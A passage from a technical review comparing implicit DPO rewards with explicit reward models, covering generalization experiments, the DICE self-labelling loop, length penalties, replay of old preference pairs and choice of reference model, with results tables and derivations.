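| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Implicit | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Explicit | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |

The DPO models are competitive on the first four sections but score close to chance on the older preference sets, where the explicit reward models reach about 75%. Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO models fail to generalize to these sets. However, the models in the table differ in size, base model and training data as well as in the type of reward. An explicit reward model trained on comparisons similar to those in the older sets would have an advantage unrelated to its design.

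### Explicit and implicit rewards trained on the same data

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) removed this confusion by training both kinds of reward from the same starting models on the same pairs. The starting models were Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. The three training sets were human-labelled dialogues from Anthropic, votes by Chatbot Arena users, and UltraFeedback, which was labelled by GPT-4. They tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five other datasets.

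Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the two rewards were about equally accurate on familiar data, at 76.7% for the implicit reward and 76.6% for the explicit one. On the other datasets, the averages fell to 63.5% for the implicit reward and 66.3% for the explicit one. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% of those on unfamiliar data. Across all their shifted settings, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The shift to unfamiliar data affected accuracy more than the choice of reward did, since even the explicit models lost about ten points.

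The pattern has exceptions. For a Gemma-2B model trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward ranked UltraFeedback pairs slightly better than the explicit reward, at 67.0% against 66.2%. The explicit reward had a much larger lead, 68.9% against 64.0%, for a model trained on Anthropic's dialogues and tested on Nectar, another dataset labelled by GPT-4.

Lin and colleagues also tested shifts in prompts and in responses separately. For shifted prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. For shifted responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 labelled. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases.

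They also ran Gemma-2B on RewardBench, this time with matched training data. Training on UltraFeedback gave an average of 63.8% for the implicit reward and 69.4% for the explicit one. With Chatbot Arena data, the implicit reward scored higher, at 60.1% compared with 56.3%.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. Each prompt in this benchmark calls for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, and the reward must pick the response in that style. The explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 family, an open series built on Llama 3.1, ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the DPO model with the same 8B backbone. The two DPO models tested picked the right response out of four 30% to 31% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so these figures measure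 sensitivity to requested style more than agreement with people.

Lin and colleagues also tested how the difference affects a self-training loop. They started with a Gemma-2B model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and ran the loop for two rounds on a new set of prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Source of labels | Before DPO | After DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
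|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Self-labelling added 1.04 points, while the explicit model added 3.77. This was a weak form of the loop because the algorithm keeps using the implicit reward from the first DPO model as the policy changes and, unlike Chen and colleagues' method, does not correct for response length. The comparison covers only one small model, so it gives little evidence of how large the gap would be elsewhere.

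### Judging without learning to generate

A common explanation for the gap is that an explicit reward model only has to distinguish good responses from bad ones, while an implicit reward comes from a model that also generates responses. If writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one, then by this argument the implicit reward should rank responses less accurately.

Razin and colleagues show that this argument fails, because the log-ratio measures a relative change in probability. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's total probability of a correct response satisfies

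$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)\le \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy's implicit reward can rank responses perfectly while the policy still writes a correct answer only about once in seven billion attempts.

Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles in their experiment, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every large graph. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The chosen response was a valid cycle, and the rejected one listed the same vertices in an order that did not form a cycle. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on 1,000 such pairs and tested it on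 200.

The implicit reward reached an accuracy of 0.993 on the test pairs, slightly above the explicit reward's 0.980. Yet when the same model tried once to write a cycle for each training and test graph, none was correct. Single attempts cannot prove that the model would never succeed, but they show that accurate ranking did not depend on being able to generate the answers. The result concerns only ranking accuracy, so the difficulty of generation may still help explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes do worse than those trained with RLHF.

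### Why the implicit reward follows particular tokens

Razin and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the whole response by a trained weight vector to get a score. A language model instead multiplies the representation at each position by a separate vector for every token in its vocabulary to get next-token probabilities.

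Suppose that training changes only these final weights and leaves the representations fixed. After one step on a pair $(y_w,y_l)$, the explicit reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

$$\Delta r=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g=\sigma(r_l-r_w)$ is the usual weight on the pair, $h$ is a hidden representation and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The reward rises if the new response's representation is closer in direction to the chosen response than to the rejected one. The particular words matter only through the representation, so a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain as well.

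For the implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Each comparison has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in a training response, it is

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a\mid c_b)-\pi(b\mid c_a)+\sum_v \pi(v\mid c_a)\,\pi(v\mid c_b)$$

where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the texts that come before the two tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. It is often negative when they differ but either would fit in the other's place, which is typical of synonyms. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from its alternatives, including those that mean the same thing.

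A one-token example shows the effect. Suppose the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected answer is "no", and training raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. A logit is a token's score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The words "sure" and "never" do not appear in the training pair. With $\beta=0.1$, the results are:

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
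|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.726 | 0.060 |
| sure | 0.20 | 0.134 | −0.040 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.074 | −0.140 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.067 | −0.040 |

"Sure" means the same as the chosen answer, "yes", but its reward falls by the same amount as the reward for "never". The training step does not change the weights of either word, so their probabilities change only because all probabilities must sum to one. An explicit reward model would raise the reward for "sure" and lower it for "never" if its representations place "sure" near "yes" and "never" near "no".

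Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result under four assumptions: the hidden representations stay fixed, every training response is a single token, both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, and gradient descent uses a sufficiently small learning rate. On test pairs whose tokens never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward then has an accuracy of exactly 0.5, however long training lasts. The explicit reward eventually ranks such a pair correctly if the pair is ranked correctly by the direction that separates chosen from rejected training representations by the widest margin. The explicit reward therefore has no guaranteed advantage if the representations are organized so that this direction ranks the test pairs poorly.

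Real DPO training violates the first two assumptions because it updates the whole network and its responses contain hundreds of tokens, many of which also occur in the test responses. The theorem describes a mechanism that could reduce accuracy, but measuring its effect in practice requires experiments.

### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used statements from a personality test and wrote four responses that agree with a statement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four that disagree. They trained four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. The implicit and explicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, even on new statements. With reworded responses such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward still scored 1.0, but the implicit reward scored 0.022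 on the training statements and 0.019 on new ones.

An accuracy of 0.02 means that the reward ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Training toward "yes" had lowered other expressions of agreement below expressions of disagreement. The whole network was trainable, so the problem does not depend on fixed representations. But the setting was extremely narrow, with only two reworded agreements and two reworded disagreements, so the figure reflects a handful of sentence pairs repeated across many statements.

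More realistic data gave much smaller effects. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested them on samples of 200. GPT-4.1 reworded the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap as possible, and also translated them into French and Spanish. For new domains, they used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench and mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. The table shows average accuracy.

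| Test pairs, after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| RewardBench code | 0.754 | 0.830 |

The explicit reward was better on all four versions of UltraFeedback. But paraphrasing hurt both rewards about equally, by 6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit one, and translation hurt the explicit reward more. Most of the implicit reward's disadvantage was already present on the original test set. Razin and colleagues attribute this initial gap to the same mechanism, since new responses to similar prompts also express familiar content in different words. That is plausible, but the paraphrase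 results alone do not show that the implicit reward is more sensitive to wording.

The gap on the original test set also looks inconsistent with the equal accuracies that Lin and colleagues found. The amount of training data may explain this. Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback samples and chose their settings by validation accuracy, whereas Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs until both rewards fitted more than 99% of them. A reward that depends on specific words benefits more from training on many different responses.

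On new domains, the implicit reward did as well as the explicit reward or better. It led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and 8 on code, and tied on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for these leads. Such results depend heavily on the training set. When the researchers trained a second set of models on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, both rewards scored 0.97 on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench mathematics the explicit reward scored 0.988 and the implicit reward 0.515, reversing the earlier result. The RewardBench pairs match a reference solution with a model's incorrect attempt, so differences in style may partly explain these swings. The implicit reward still led on code, 0.740 to 0.604.

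In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Razin and colleagues also ruled out two simpler explanations. The explicit reward gave similar results when it averaged the representations of all positions in the response, instead of using only the final one as is standard, so the implicit reward's dependence on every position did not explain the difference. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward made little difference. The pattern held across several learning rates and values of beta.

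### Agreement with GPT-4o on the policy's own outputs

None of these accuracy tests measured a policy's reward on that policy's own responses. Chen and colleagues did so for Zephyr-7B, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback. They took 500 pairs of its responses from the first round of their self-training loop, asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was better, and measured how often each of three rewards agreed with GPT-4o.

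| Reward | Training pairs | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's implicit reward | 60,000 | 0.698 |
| Explicit model, same base model and data | 60,000 | 0.624 |
| Explicit model from an outside developer | 555,000 | 0.656 |

The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 349 pairs, 37 more than the explicit model trained on the same data and 21 more than the one trained on nine times as many pairs. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the rewards disagreed with each other, which is needed to judge whether these leads could be chance. If two rewards disagree on 30% of the pairs, a lead of 37 is about three standard errors and unlikely to be sampling error, while a lead of 21 is about 1.7 standard errors and could be.

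The way the pairs were chosen is a bigger problem. Each pair consisted of the responses that the implicit reward, with a length penalty, had ranked best and worst out of 16. The test therefore used pairs whose implicit rewards differed widely. The explicit models had to rank the same pairs, even when they gave both responses similar scores.

This selection can create a large gap between equally good rewards. Suppose that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, and that two rewards measure it with independent, normally distributed errors of the same size. If each reward ranks 57% of random pairs correctly, and each test pair consists of the responses that the first reward scores highest and lowest out of 16, then the first reward will rank about 70% of the test pairs correctly and the second only about 57%. This 13-point gap is larger than either difference in the table,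 and it would come entirely from using the first reward to select the pairs.

The loop trains on pairs like these, so the figure of 0.698 still suggests that GPT-4o would dispute roughly three in ten of its labels. But it does not show that the implicit reward is a better labeller than the explicit models, because they would have picked different responses as best and worst.

The results are also uncertain because GPT-4o was the only judge. It has biases, possibly including ones toward length or formatting, and no human labels were available to check its judgments on these pairs. The implicit reward and the matched explicit model were both trained on UltraFeedback data labelled by GPT-4, a closely related model, so their agreement with GPT-4o may partly reflect shared preferences. The larger explicit model was trained on a different mixture of preferences, and its rankings could differ from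 GPT-4o's for that reason alone.

### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested the reward on different kinds of prompts. Chen and colleagues took their prompts from UltraFeedback, the dataset on which the implicit reward was trained, so only the responses were new. Lin and colleagues used new prompts as well as new responses in their loop, and the explicit reward produced the better policy. An implicit reward could therefore be adequate on prompts from its training dataset but less reliable on others.

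Dependence on particular tokens may also do less harm when the responses being compared come from the same model. Such responses tend to use similar vocabulary and phrasing, so the same idea appears less often in unfamiliar words. Sensitivity to tokens may even help when two responses differ by a single incorrect word. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues offers some support. Most of its pairs come from a single model, GPT-4o, with subtle errors in the rejected response. In one pair, the only difference is that a description of Schrödinger's cat wrongly uses "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and an explicit reward model scored the two versions 4.47 and 4.48. DPO models did better on this benchmark than comparable explicit reward models. But the pairs did not come from the policies under test, so the link to self-labelling remains a hypothesis.

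A fairer test would sample a set of responses to each prompt from the current policy and use each reward to select the best and worst. Independent judges, ideally including people, would then label both sets of pairs without knowing which reward was used to select them, seeing each pair in both orders. A separate random sample would show how the rewards compare on pairs selected without either one. If the two rewards rank 30% of these random pairs differently, detecting a difference in accuracy of four percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,500 pairs. The test also needs repeating in later rounds, because both the policy and its implicit reward will have changed.

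## Running a training round on the model's own scores

Chen and colleagues' method, DICE (short for "DPO implicit rewards"), turns the implicit reward's imperfect rankings into training pairs. It requires a model already trained with DPO, the reference model from that training, and some of the original preference pairs.

### The steps of a round

Let $\pi_0$ be the DPO-trained model and $\pi_{-1}$ its original reference model. Round $t$ starts from $\pi_{t-1}$ and produces $\pi_t$:

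1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from $\pi_{t-1}$.
2. Score each response with the implicit reward minus a penalty for length.
3. For each prompt, mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Mix in pairs from the original preference dataset, so that they make up a share $\gamma$ of the training data.
5. Run DPO on the mixture, starting from $\pi_{t-1}$ and using a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

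The score in step 2 is

$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}-\alpha\,\ell(y)$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the length of the response in characters and $\alpha$ sets the penalty.

Scoring and training use different reference models. Scoring $\pi_{t-1}$ must use $\pi_{t-2}$ as the reference, because the log-ratio of $\pi_{t-1}$ against itself is zero for every response. Training uses $\pi_{t-1}$ as the reference, so every pair starts with a gap of zero and the same weight in the loss. If training kept the older reference, the model would already rank most of its self-labelled pairs correctly, since its own scores supplied the labels, and the pairs with the widest gaps would have almost no effect on training.

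Sampling many responses makes the labels more accurate, because the best and worst of 16 usually differ more than two random responses do. Under the earlier assumptions, a reward that ranks 57% of random pairs correctly would rank about 64% of best-and-worst pairs correctly with five samples per prompt and about 70% with 16. Each extra sample helps less, and *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar loop for models that answer questions about images, reports similar results with three, five and ten samples. Taking the extremes also favours responses whose scores are extreme for a bad reason, such as length.

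Chen and colleagues used the same set of about 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts in every round. With 16 responses per prompt, both models have to score about 160,000 responses per round. Training is short by comparison, with 300 steps of 32 pairs, or a single pass over 9,600 pairs. The code repository, sail-sg's *Bootstrapping with DPO Implicit Rewards (DICE)* (2024), recommends eight A100 GPUs and links to the trained models from the first two rounds, so others can recompute the scores.

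### A worked round

Suppose the model has written three responses to a prompt. Beta is 1, so the implicit reward equals the log-ratio, and the penalty is 0.005 per character.

| Response | Length in characters | Log-ratio | Length penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,800 | 12 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 9 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Short | 900 | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

The penalty changes the chosen response from the long one to the medium one. The short response is rejected either way, so the length difference within the pair falls from 900 characters to 100.

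DPO now trains on the medium and short responses. The policy and its reference model are identical at first, so the loss on this pair starts at 0.69. DICE uses hard labels, so it doesn't use the scores of 4.0 and −2.5 again, and it would treat a pair whose scores differed by only 0.1 the same way.

Suppose training raises the medium response's log-probability by 1 and lowers the short one's by 2. The gap is then 3, and the loss falls to 0.05. If the same two responses came up in the next round, their log-ratios would be 1 and −2, because scoring would compare the new model only with the one just before it and would no longer count the 9 and 2 from the earlier training.

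### Searching for the length penalty

The penalty is there because the plain implicit reward favours long responses. In the first round with Zephyr, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues look for the $\alpha$ that brings this average difference as close to zero as possible:

$$\alpha^\star=\arg\min_\alpha\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]\Big|$$

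The search needs no new samples or training. Every candidate value of $\alpha$ re-ranks the same scored responses and gives a new set of pairs. For the three responses above, the result changes at three values of $\alpha$:

| Penalty per character | Chosen | Rejected | Length difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00375 | Long | Short | +900 |
| 0.00375 to 0.0111 | Medium | Short | +100 |
| 0.0111 to 0.07 | Medium | Long | −800 |
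| Above 0.07 | Short | Long | −900 |

Over thousands of prompts, these jumps average out into a nearly smooth curve. The curve never rises, because a larger penalty can only shorten the chosen response or lengthen the rejected one, so almost any search method will find where it crosses zero. The paper's main text mentions a random search, while its appendix mentions a Bayesian optimizer. For Zephyr, the search yielded a penalty of 0.023, which changed the average difference from 1,031 to −21.

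The objective in Chen and colleagues' first version minimized the average absolute length difference between the two responses in a pair. Two pairs with differences of +500 and −500 score zero under the final objective and 500 under the earlier one. The final version removes the overall bias toward longer responses but still allows a long response to win when its implicit reward is high enough.

Beta multiplies the log-ratio but not the penalty, so the ranking depends on $\alpha/\beta$. A wrong beta doesn't change the order of plain implicit rewards, but it can change the order of penalized ones. With beta at 0.1 and the penalty still at 0.005, the scores in the worked round would be −7.8, −4.1 and −4.3, and the long response would become the rejected one.

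Chen and colleagues do not report which beta they used in the score with the penalty of 0.023, even in the appendix on the search. They trained with values of 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an extra four-character token would have to add about 0.9 to the log-ratio to offset its penalty. The policy would have to make each extra token about 2.5 times as probable as the reference model does, which seems too much for one DPO run. At 0.01, the log-ratio would have to increase ten times as much. The code may have left beta out of the score, which would reduce the required increase to 0.09. Anyone reusing the method should repeat the search instead of copying 0.023.

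### Results against continued training on old pairs

Chen and colleagues ran DICE on Zephyr 7B and on a Llama 3 8B model, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. They compared it with further DPO on the old pairs and with a loop that prompts the model to grade its own responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

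| Method | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69 | 10.17 | 18.20 | 22.32 |
| Old pairs, fixed reference, round 1 | 13.40 | 14.13 | 20.22 | 24.78 |
| Old pairs, fixed reference, round 2 | 4.96 | 1.89 | 21.04 | 24.04 |
| Old pairs, new reference, round 2 | 4.58 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 23.55 |
| Prompted self-grading, round 1 | 15.36 | 13.96 | 20.30 | 26.46 |
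| Prompted self-grading, round 2 | 14.14 | 13.47 | 21.80 | 27.99 |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03 | 18.15 | 25.08 | 33.52 |
| DICE, round 2 | 20.71 | 18.45 | 27.55 | 39.13 |

DICE gained 8.02 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Zephyr and 9.35 with Llama 3. A second round of training on the old preference pairs badly degraded Zephyr, which Chen and colleagues attribute to stale data and overfitting. Llama 3 kept improving slightly. Comparing DICE with the best result from the old pairs alone is a fairer measure of what self-labelling adds, and DICE leads that result by 7.31 points for Zephyr and 5.05 for Llama 3.

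Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2 for tuning. They chose beta for each method and model by its score there, and for DICE they chose the share of old pairs in the same way. DICE therefore had more settings to pick from than the other methods, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so this selection might explain a point or two of the gain but not eight points. The Arena-Hard results support that reading. Chen and colleagues used the same settings there without further tuning, and DICE gained 8.28 points with Zephyr and 16.81 with Llama 3.

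A third round of DICE lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 14.02 for Zephyr and 20.61 for Llama 3, both below their first-round scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the drop, but they did not test new ones.

### What the length penalty and the old pairs contribute

Removing the length penalty reduced Zephyr's first-round gain by about half when half of the training pairs were old, and by about nine-tenths when none were. The table shows Zephyr's results after one round, with and without old pairs in the training data.

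| Share of old pairs | Penalty per character | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| 0 | 0.023 | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| 0 | 0.046 | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 15.92 | 19.08 | 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 19.03 | 17.67 | 1,848 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 14.91 | 10.80 | 1,185 |

With neither the penalty nor old pairs, the loop added only 0.63 points to Zephyr's starting score of 12.69. Doubling the penalty was nearly as bad as having none, because the model wrote very short responses. Even with the balanced pairs, Zephyr's average response grew from 1,444 characters to 1,879 after two rounds of DICE.

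Another option is to leave the pairs as they are and penalize length in the DPO loss. With no old pairs, Zephyr scored 16.30% with a weaker penalty and 16.03% with a stronger one, compared with 18.88% for balancing the pairs. The weaker penalty did not shorten the responses.

Mixing in old pairs is a form of experience replay, a technique from continual learning in which a model revisits earlier data so that it does not forget what it learned. Chen and colleagues describe the replayed pairs as human preference data, although GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. The best share differed between the two models:

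| Share of old pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 0.1 | not tested | not tested | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 0.25 | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

Zephyr did best when half of its training data was old, and Llama 3 when a tenth was. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs less old data because it writes better responses. But the evidence that old data helps at all is weak. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3 did no better with a tenth than with none, and Zephyr's confidence intervals for none and half overlap. Zephyr also did worse with a quarter than with none, which is hard to explain except as noise. It is clearer that too much old data hurts, especially for Llama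 3.

The AlpacaEval 2 figures appear to be the better of two rounds. If so, replay made little difference to Zephyr in the first round (19.03% with replay, 18.88% without) and helped mainly by letting the model improve again in the second.

The first-round pairs also work with other losses. Training Zephyr on the DICE mixture instead of the old pairs alone raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.83% to 18.51% with IPO and from 13.92% to 14.88% with KTO. With IPO, though, responses grew to 2,729 characters despite the balanced pairs.

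### Starting with 2,000 labelled pairs

DICE started from models that had already trained on all of UltraFeedback, about 60,000 pairs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, started a similar loop with 2,000 labelled pairs, or 3.3% of the dataset. They first trained a Mistral-7B model on these pairs with DPO, then ran three rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts.

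Their rounds differ from DICE's. The model writes only two responses per prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward becomes the preferred response. The reference model for scoring is always the one from before any preference training, so the score reflects everything learned since. The rounds use no length penalty or replay.

Kim and colleagues also soften the labels they trust least. During training, they find the 10% of pairs on which the model is least confident in the assigned label and replace the usual loss with

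$$-\big(0.9\log p+0.1\log(1-p)\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the chosen response wins. This loss is lowest at $p=0.9$, or a reward gap of 2.2, so training stops widening the gap there. To judge confidence, they extrapolate from the reference model through the current one, which approximates a model with more preference training.

After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 9.03% to 15.39%. Zephyr 7B, which used the same base model and all the UltraFeedback labels, scored 11.75%. However, Zephyr was not trained on fresh samples, so the result does not show that 2,000 labels are as good as 60,000. The raw win rate rose more, from 7.68% to 21.13%, as one would expect if responses were getting longer.

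More labelled pairs still helped:

| Labelled pairs at the start | After DPO on these pairs | After two self-labelled rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.85 | 10.36 | 2.51 |
| About 1,000 | 7.68 | 12.36 | 4.68 |
| 2,000 | 9.03 | 16.23 | 7.20 |
| About 6,000 | 11.37 | 18.52 | 7.15 |

The gain from self-labelling grew until about 2,000 pairs and then levelled off. With 2,000 pairs, the result was higher after two rounds than after three (15.39%). These figures depend on which pairs are in the starting set. Three random sets of 2,000 gave 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38%, so the 0.98-point gain that Kim and colleagues credit to softening the labels could be due to chance.

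The loop can start without preference pairs. Kim and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B as the policy and its base model as the reference, so the first scores reflected what instruction tuning had changed. The win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%. Stronger models also gained little when the loop started from 2,000 labelled pairs. Compared with DPO on those pairs alone, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 0.86 points and Phi-3 14B gained 1.07.

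### Fresh samples or good labels

DICE changes both the responses and the labels, so its advantage over training on the old pairs does not show which change matters more. Chen and colleagues suspect that fresh samples are one of the main sources of the gain. They argue that DPO can bring its loss to zero by suppressing only the rejected responses in its dataset. If the model writes some bad response 90% of the time and the fixed dataset never includes it, the best response can never have a probability above 10%. Sampling from the model would almost certainly produce the bad response, but training would suppress it only if the score ranked it lowest.

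Fresh samples with random labels would teach the model nothing on average, because every pair has the same weight at the start of a round and is equally likely to push the model in either direction. If a share $p$ of the labels is correct, and errors are equally likely on every pair, the average push toward better responses is proportional to $2p-1$. This push is 40% as strong as with perfect labels when 70% of the labels are correct, and 14% as strong when 57% are correct.

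Kim and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained their first-round model for a second round with each of four labellers, leaving out the softened labels.

| Source of labels for the second round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Log-ratio against the original model | 15.08 | 19.56 |
| Log-ratio against the previous model, as in DICE | 13.73 | 17.66 |
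| PairRM, an outside preference model | 13.57 | 13.72 |
| Log-probability with no reference model | 12.83 | 12.35 |

Training on the worst labeller's labels still gained 2.26 points, about half of the 4.51 gained with the best. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from fresh samples, even with mediocre labels. But log-probability is not a random labeller. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses it as the reward in a theoretical model of self-training, where each round shifts probability toward responses that are already likely under the model. The comparison also has no random-label control, and some of its differences are no larger than the variation between starting sets.

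Fresh samples can hurt training when they are badly labelled. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran a loop on Pythia 2.8B in which an explicit preference model labelled the new responses. They used a separate reward model to define the true preferences, so they could flip a known share of the original labels and measure the harm. The table gives win rates against the starting model, where 50% means no improvement.

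| Original labels flipped | DPO on the fixed pairs | Loop, round 1 | Loop, round 2 | Loop, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.62 | 53.04 | 78.01 | 84.30 |
| 30% | 65.96 | 53.42 | 57.56 | 67.21 |
| 45% | 52.10 | 24.42 | 18.65 | 16.76 |

With 45% of the labels flipped, DPO on the fixed pairs did no harm. The loop made the model worse in every round, even though each round trained on fresh samples.

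Zhang and colleagues also compared how accurately explicit and implicit rewards identify the best and worst of 2 to 16 sampled responses. The explicit reward was more accurate at every sample size. This conflicts with the agreement test by Chen and colleagues, but the implicit reward selected the pairs in that test, which gave it an advantage. The newer test may favor the explicit reward, because it used an explicit reward model as the stand-in for true preferences. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to draw one set of responses from a DPO-trained model and train on it three times, once each with random labels, the model's own labels and labels from a much stronger judge.

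### Later tests on other models

Li and colleagues adapted the DICE loop to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, to stop it from describing objects that are not in them. They started from a model fine-tuned on 5,700 human-annotated examples, with no preference training. As in DICE, they compute the log-ratio from the two most recent models, but they average it over tokens instead of searching for a length penalty. They also score each response with the image removed and penalize it if that score is higher.

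For the 7B model, the rate of invented objects on Object HalBench, a test with 300 images, fell from 24.0% after fine-tuning to 17.3% after one round and 8.7% after two. Two rounds on fixed human-annotated pairs reached only 17.3%. Self-labelling explains only part of this result. The loss also trains the model to favour the chosen response more when given the real image than when given a damaged one. With the ordinary DPO loss alone, the rate after two rounds was 18.0%. Scoring the responses without the image still gave 15.2%, close to the 14.1% from scoring them only with the image. A score computed without the image is a poor guide to whether an object is there, so much of the improvement must have come from other parts of the method.

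The evidence for loops that use implicit rewards still comes mainly from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated DPO on a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It always used the latest model's responses as chosen and the initial model's as rejected, without scoring them. Personality traits planted in the model, such as misanthropy, could grow stronger over the rounds when each round continued from the latest weights, as DICE does, but not when each round restarted from the initial model.

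## Choosing the reference model and the number of rounds

A self-labelling round uses a reference model twice, once when scoring the responses and once when training the policy on the resulting pairs. DICE uses a different reference model for each step and replaces both in every round. These choices, together with beta and the number of rounds, determine how far the loop moves the policy. Under ideal conditions, the formula for the DPO optimum gives the exact result of every round.

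### Repeated rounds as a falling beta

Assume unlimited data, a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, and soft labels from the implicit reward. The label for a pair is the probability $\sigma(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)$ that the first response wins. Let $p_0$ be the original reference model and $p_1$ the model after ordinary DPO. If ordinary DPO is round 1, self-labelling starts in round 2, which DICE would call round 1.

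The DPO loss on a pair is lowest when the win probability implied by the new model equals the label. With DICE's reference models, this requires

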